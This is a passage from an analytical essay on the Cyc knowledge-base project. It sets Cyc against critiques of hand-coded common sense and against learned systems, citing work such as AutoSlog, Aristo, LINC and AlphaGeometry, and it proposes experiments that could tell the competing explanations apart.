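Language models provide evidence that neither side had in 1991, and it supports one part of Dreyfus's argument but counts against another. Models trained only on text can answer a great many everyday questions without a body or any experience of daily life. This counts against the claim that such knowledge comes only from living in the world. But the models' knowledge is spread over billions of numbers adjusted during training, not stored as a list of sentences, and nobody can read the rules off those numbers. This fits Dreyfus's claim that facts and rules were the wrong form for common sense, although one successful alternative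 doesn't prove that sentences could never have worked.

Many of Cyc's known gaps have little to do with this dispute. For example, Cyc lacked the fact that bread is not a drink, which someone could have added in one line.

### Whose common sense

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing AI laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s. Knowledge engineers were translating what experts knew, since they chose what to ask, interpreted the answers and decided what to leave out. But Forsythe noticed that they talked about "extracting" or "acquiring" knowledge, as if it were a substance that an expert could hand over. She also found that they tended to count textbook material as knowledge and to overlook what everybody in a workplace knows. She held that common sense is always local, so a universal version is a contradiction in terms.

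The sociologist Harry Collins saw something similar at the University of Bath, where he watched a knowledge engineer interview an expert at growing crystals. They talked mostly about textbook information, although much of the expert's skill came from experience. Collins argued that people learn such skills by belonging to a community whose members agree on what counts as a good crystal or a genuine Rembrandt, and that the written rules make sense only to someone who already shares those judgements. Forsythe thought Collins still treated culture too much as a single thing, and wanted to know whose culture decided what counted as skill.

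Alison Adam, a historian of computing, questioned one of Cyc's examples of American common sense, that drivers are unlikely to get a speeding ticket if they are less than five miles an hour over the limit. She pointed out that this may depend on the driver's age, sex and race. She also doubted that microtheories would solve the problem, because Cyc's staff still chose which outlooks deserved one. Cyc had microtheories for capitalism and Marxism, but might never get one for feminist economists who count unpaid housework.

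Cyc's contents support these critics in at least one respect. *The Index and the Mechanical Mind* reports that OpenCyc's category "terrorist" had hundreds of subclasses, including terrorists who were dentists, and that "gender" was filed under a topic for intelligence analysts. Cox found a similar slant in ResearchCyc, which covered the appointment of ambassadors but had no baseball teams. Intelligence agencies and the military had paid for much of the work, so it is not surprising that Cyc covered diplomats and terrorists better than sport.

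This explains why Cyc's coverage was uneven, and we would expect more failures on subjects that neither the staff nor the customers cared about. It doesn't explain why Cyc did poorly in chemistry, where the Halo teams all worked from the same textbook. It also doesn't explain why learned systems did better, since the text they learn from also overrepresents some people and places.

The critics' point about tacit knowledge covers two kinds of knowledge. Some knowledge goes unsaid because it is too obvious, such as the fact that tap water contains salts, but people can write it down once somebody notices that it is missing. Other knowledge may be impossible to put into words, such as a crystal grower's feel for the right moment to lower the temperature. Nearly all of Cyc's recorded failures involve the first kind. This may be because outsiders tested it only with questions in words, which could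 not reveal failures of the second kind.

### Learning from data instead

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for learning over hand-written knowledge in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the subject into a program. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. Eventually, a general method overtakes theirs by using far more computing power to search or learn. Sutton does not discuss Cyc, but it is a very clear example of the approach he warned against.

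The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still building in knowledge, but now through the design of the networks and the preparation of the data. A network for recognising pictures, for example, is often structured to treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right. Brooks was correct about this, but a network's structure takes only a few pages of code and suits any kind of picture, whereas Cyc's staff had to write new entries for every subject.

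Two comparisons test the argument on material close to Cyc's. The first is unusually clean because the hand-built and learned components did the same job in the same system. In the early 1990s, a program at the University of Massachusetts read news reports of terrorist attacks and filled in a form with the victims, weapons and suspects. It relied on a dictionary of patterns, such as "<victim> was kidnapped", which two skilled graduate students had spent about 1,500 hours writing. *Automatically Constructing a Dictionary for Information Extraction Tasks* (Ellen Riloff, 1993) describes replacing this dictionary with one generated by a program called AutoSlog.

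1. AutoSlog took a news report in which somebody had already marked the correct answers, for example "the diplomat" as a victim.
2. It found the sentence in which the answer first appeared, such as "the diplomat was kidnapped".
3. It compared the sentence with a short list of grammatical templates. Here the answer was the subject of a passive verb.
4. It proposed the pattern "<victim> was kidnapped".
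5. A person looked through the proposals and kept the good ones. A report that "they took" a child produced a pattern with "took", which the reviewer rejected because people take all sorts of things.

The review took five hours. On two sets of 100 new reports, the program's score with the AutoSlog dictionary was 98 per cent of its score with the hand-written one.

The five hours leave out the work of marking the answers, which had been done for a competition. Riloff later reported that a person needs about eight hours to mark 160 texts. At that rate, the roughly 1,500 texts in the collection would take

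1,500 / 160 × 8 = 75 hours,

and the total would be 80 hours instead of 1,500. People who know the subject can also mark texts without learning a formal language. AutoSlog's patterns were shallow, and it could not have worked out that a kidnapped diplomat is unlikely to attend a meeting. Still, it learned useful knowledge from text in 1993 without a large store of common sense to start from, which Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered necessary for learning on any scale.

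The second comparison involves Aristo, a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build a system that could pass school science exams. Paul Allen, who had paid for the Halo pilot, later founded the institute, and Aristo's leader, Peter Clark, had worked on SRI's chemistry system for the pilot. In 2016 the best system in a public contest answered just under 60 per cent of eighth-grade science questions correctly. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2019 Aristo correctly answered over 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade exam, and over 83 per cent on the twelfth-grade exam.

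Aristo combined eight methods of answering. Some reasoned over facts that programs had extracted from text, and others searched for sentences that matched the question. Most of the improvement came from language models trained on general text and then on exam questions. Nobody entered the facts of eighth-grade science by hand. Aristo's exam was easier than Halo's in some ways, since it required no written answers or explanations. Aristo's scores also fell when the team added wrong answers chosen to mislead it.

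GPT-4 provides a closer comparison with Halo. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which covered the full syllabus and was given to it in English. SRI's Halo system had scored the equivalent of a 3 on questions covering 70 pages of material, and engineers translated each question for it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and school exams no longer separate the leading models. These models also choose between WordNet senses better than older methods do.

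These results strongly suggest that learning was the better route in the end, but they don't show that Lenat chose badly in 1984. There was no web to learn from then, and computers were far too slow to train anything like a modern language model. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that entering knowledge by hand was the fastest method for that decade, and they expected learning to take over later. They also mocked researchers who thought "If only our neural net were big enough." In hindsight, dismissing that idea was their worst misjudgement, although it took another 25 years and an enormous increase in computing power to show this.

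Hand-written knowledge also worked better in some narrow fields than you would expect from Sutton's argument. In the 2025 test, for example, DXplain did as well as two general language models.

### How learned systems fail

Systems that learn from data can also fail outside their original domain, as users of the Leeds program for abdominal pain found. Modern models are trained on so much text that few subjects are completely new to them, but their accuracy still depends on how closely a case resembles their training data.

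In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It was presumably relying partly on what people usually write.

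A test of medical reasoning gave a similar result. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". Clinicians confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 questions. A doctor who knew why the other options were wrong would hardly notice the change, but all six models did worse. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, and by about 38 for Llama 3.3. Newer models would probably lose less, since the two that reasoned step by step lost the least.

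A hand-built system would fail differently on such a test. If a program can prove from its rules that four options are wrong, it doesn't matter how the fifth is worded. But if the program lacks one necessary fact, it can't eliminate an option, even if it has thousands of related facts. The table lists the main differences.

| | Hand-built knowledge base | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause of failure | A missing entry or an unstated condition | An unusual case, or an unusual wording of a common one |
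| How performance drops | Abruptly, at the edge of what people entered | Usually more gradually, as cases become rarer |
| Same question in different words | Same answer, if the translation into formal terms is the same | Sometimes a different answer |
| Finding the cause | An engineer can trace the rules that the program used | Nobody can point to a single faulty entry |
| Repair | Edit the entry, then check for side effects | Add information to the question, or train the model further |

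Hand-built systems and language models can both be wrong without warning, so the difference between them matters most when someone has to correct a mistake. XCON's maintainers could find the rule that had misplaced a disk drive and fix it the same day. A language model's owner can correct one answer, but has to test widely to learn whether the model still answers similar questions wrongly.

### Forty years with little outside correction

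Liu argues that Cyc was unusually cut off from the rest of AI research. Most papers about it described ways to add knowledge to the system, and few described what people gained from using it. Others had noticed this isolation earlier. Ekbia wrote in 2008 that customers could wait years for a place on a training course, and that Cyc had become hard to judge as research once it turned commercial. Marcus, who admired the project, thought its biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it was proprietary.

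The best evidence that isolation did harm comes from Lenat's earlier mathematics program, AM, which made him famous in the 1970s. Ritchie and Hanna argued in a 1984 critique that nobody could reproduce AM from Lenat's description, and that it might not have worked quite as he said. While writing a reply, Lenat and John Seely Brown recognised why AM had done so well. It stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. Much of AM's success therefore came from a fortunate match between the language and the subject.

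Outside criticism had led Lenat to discover something about his own program, but Cyc seldom received such detailed criticism. Liu also reports that Lenat often said the source code of AM and EURISKO was lost. After Lenat's death, people found it in his old directory in a Stanford backup.

Guha, who left Cyc in the 1990s to work on web standards, gave a related explanation in a 2013 talk that Provo summarises. He said Cyc's builders expected their system to "wake up" and did not try hard to get large numbers of people to contribute. The web standards he helped design used much simpler statements, but millions of website owners could add them.

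Two open projects give good reason to doubt that openness would have rescued Cyc. Few people built on OpenCyc, although it was only a partial test because it left out most of the knowledge base. In 1999, a group at MIT started Open Mind Common Sense, a completely open project that collected hundreds of thousands of everyday statements from volunteers on the web and led to a free knowledge base called ConceptNet. Researchers used ConceptNet widely, but like Cyc, it did not gain the ability to read.

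Cyc was not completely isolated from other researchers. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University told Marcus that his group had used Cyc's representations in its research for decades, and that Cyc was still the most advanced knowledge base in the range of thoughts it could express. Secrecy therefore seems to explain why Cyc's weaknesses lasted, and why outsiders know so little about them, better than it explains how they arose.

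### Joining Cyc to a language model

By 2018 Lenat was presenting statistics and logic as complementary sources of power, in a webinar for petroleum engineers called *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer*. His last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with Marcus, makes the case in more detail. It lists 16 abilities a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its answers, weighing arguments for and against, keeping track of context, and reasoning about what other people believe. Lenat and Marcus argue that language models are weak at many of these, and that Cyc is strong at them but slow to acquire knowledge and poor at ordinary language.

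"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI: What LLMs Might Learn from Cyc" (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) suggests several ways to combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check a model's statements and reject those that contradict its knowledge base. It could generate large numbers of true sentences for models to train on, including conclusions too obvious for anyone to have written down. It could also draw further inferences from a model's output and show the source of each step. A language model could propose new assertions for Cyc and translate between English and CycL. The paper argues for these proposals with examples, but reports no experiment that compares a combined system with a language model alone. There is still no well-known public test of the full Cyc combined with a language model.

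Other researchers have tested some of the ideas without Cyc, and letting a language model propose the assertions works well. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues had GPT-3 write several million statements about the likely causes and effects of everyday events, then trained a second program to filter out the bad ones. Strict filtering left about 2.5 million, of which human judges accepted 96 per cent, compared with 87 per cent of the statements in a similar collection that people had written. Common-sense assertions, which took Cyc's staff decades, now take much less human labour to produce. But if a model can write them, it is less obvious that putting them in a separate knowledge base improves the model.

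Combining a model with a logical inference engine has a more mixed record. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate a puzzle into formal logic and a theorem prover to decide whether the conclusion follows. On artificially generated puzzles, GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher with the prover than when it reasoned in English, but the prover made little difference on puzzles people wrote in natural language.

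LINC failed on a puzzle which says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Its translation into logic left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge. Human readers supply such facts without noticing, as the doctors who used MYCIN did. Like older symbolic systems, the prover reasons reliably from the facts it is given but fails when an obvious one is missing.

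Hybrid systems have done best where people can state all the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a language model that suggests extra lines and points with a hand-built engine that derives their consequences. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier program solved 10. Language models now write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from the assumptions in the formal statement, and a person has to check only that this statement matches what they meant.

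Amazon brought a similar method to businesses in 2025 with its Automated Reasoning checks. A customer supplies a document, such as a parental leave policy. A model translates it into logical rules, an employee reviews them, and the system checks a chatbot's answers against them. Amazon reports up to 99 per cent accuracy for this verification. The rules cover one policy at one company, so the system is much closer to an expert system than to Cyc. Like AlphaGeometry, it leaves broad, informal knowledge to the language model and uses hand-checked rules for a narrow subject. Lenat and Marcus had hoped that the rules would supply broad knowledge as well.

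### Which explanations can be true together

Most of the five explanations are compatible. Cyc's staff could have recorded a narrow viewpoint, in a form that suited only part of common sense, at a company that few outsiders could inspect, while researchers elsewhere developed a better method. Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules also fit well with the success of machine learning, since a trained network can pick up regularities that nobody can state.

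The explanations conflict most clearly over where the first knowledge has to come from. Lenat held that a program must have a large hand-written store of knowledge before it can learn much from text. Language models learn from text without one, so his claim is wrong as a general rule. Their success doesn't settle whether Cyc in particular, with its formal language, needed more entries before it could read.

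The explanations also address different questions. The rise of learning explains why Cyc's approach was overtaken, but not why Cyc came last in the Halo pilot, since the other two systems were also hand-built. Too little knowledge is a poor explanation for that result, because Cyc started with much more than its rivals. The cause seems more likely to be how Cyc found and used its knowledge. None of the five explanations focuses on this, although Dreyfus and Ekbia came close when they asked how a program could tell which facts are relevant.

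More specific experiments could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge | Test Cyc on new questions after each large batch of entries | Scores keep rising, and rise faster as Cyc grows |
| Common sense is not a set of sentences | Have people confirm that every sentence needed for a question is in Cyc | Cyc still fails, even with unlimited running time |
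| A narrow viewpoint | Collect everyday questions from people in many countries and jobs | Scores vary widely with who wrote the questions |
| Learning was the better route | Train two copies of a language model, one with Cyc's assertions in English and one without | The assertions make no difference |
| Secrecy | Publish the knowledge base and let outsiders correct it | Their corrections raise scores more than the same amount of work by Cycorp's staff |

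Some of these results would be ambiguous. If Cyc failed despite having every necessary sentence, Dreyfus could say that sentences were the wrong form for the knowledge, while Lenat could say that Cyc also needed sentences about how to use the others. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a necessary sentence. The training experiment is easier to interpret, and a small version doesn't need Cycorp's cooperation because copies of the last OpenCyc release still circulate. But OpenCyc contains mostly hierarchy and few rules, so a negative result would provide little evidence about Cyc's rules, which took the most work.
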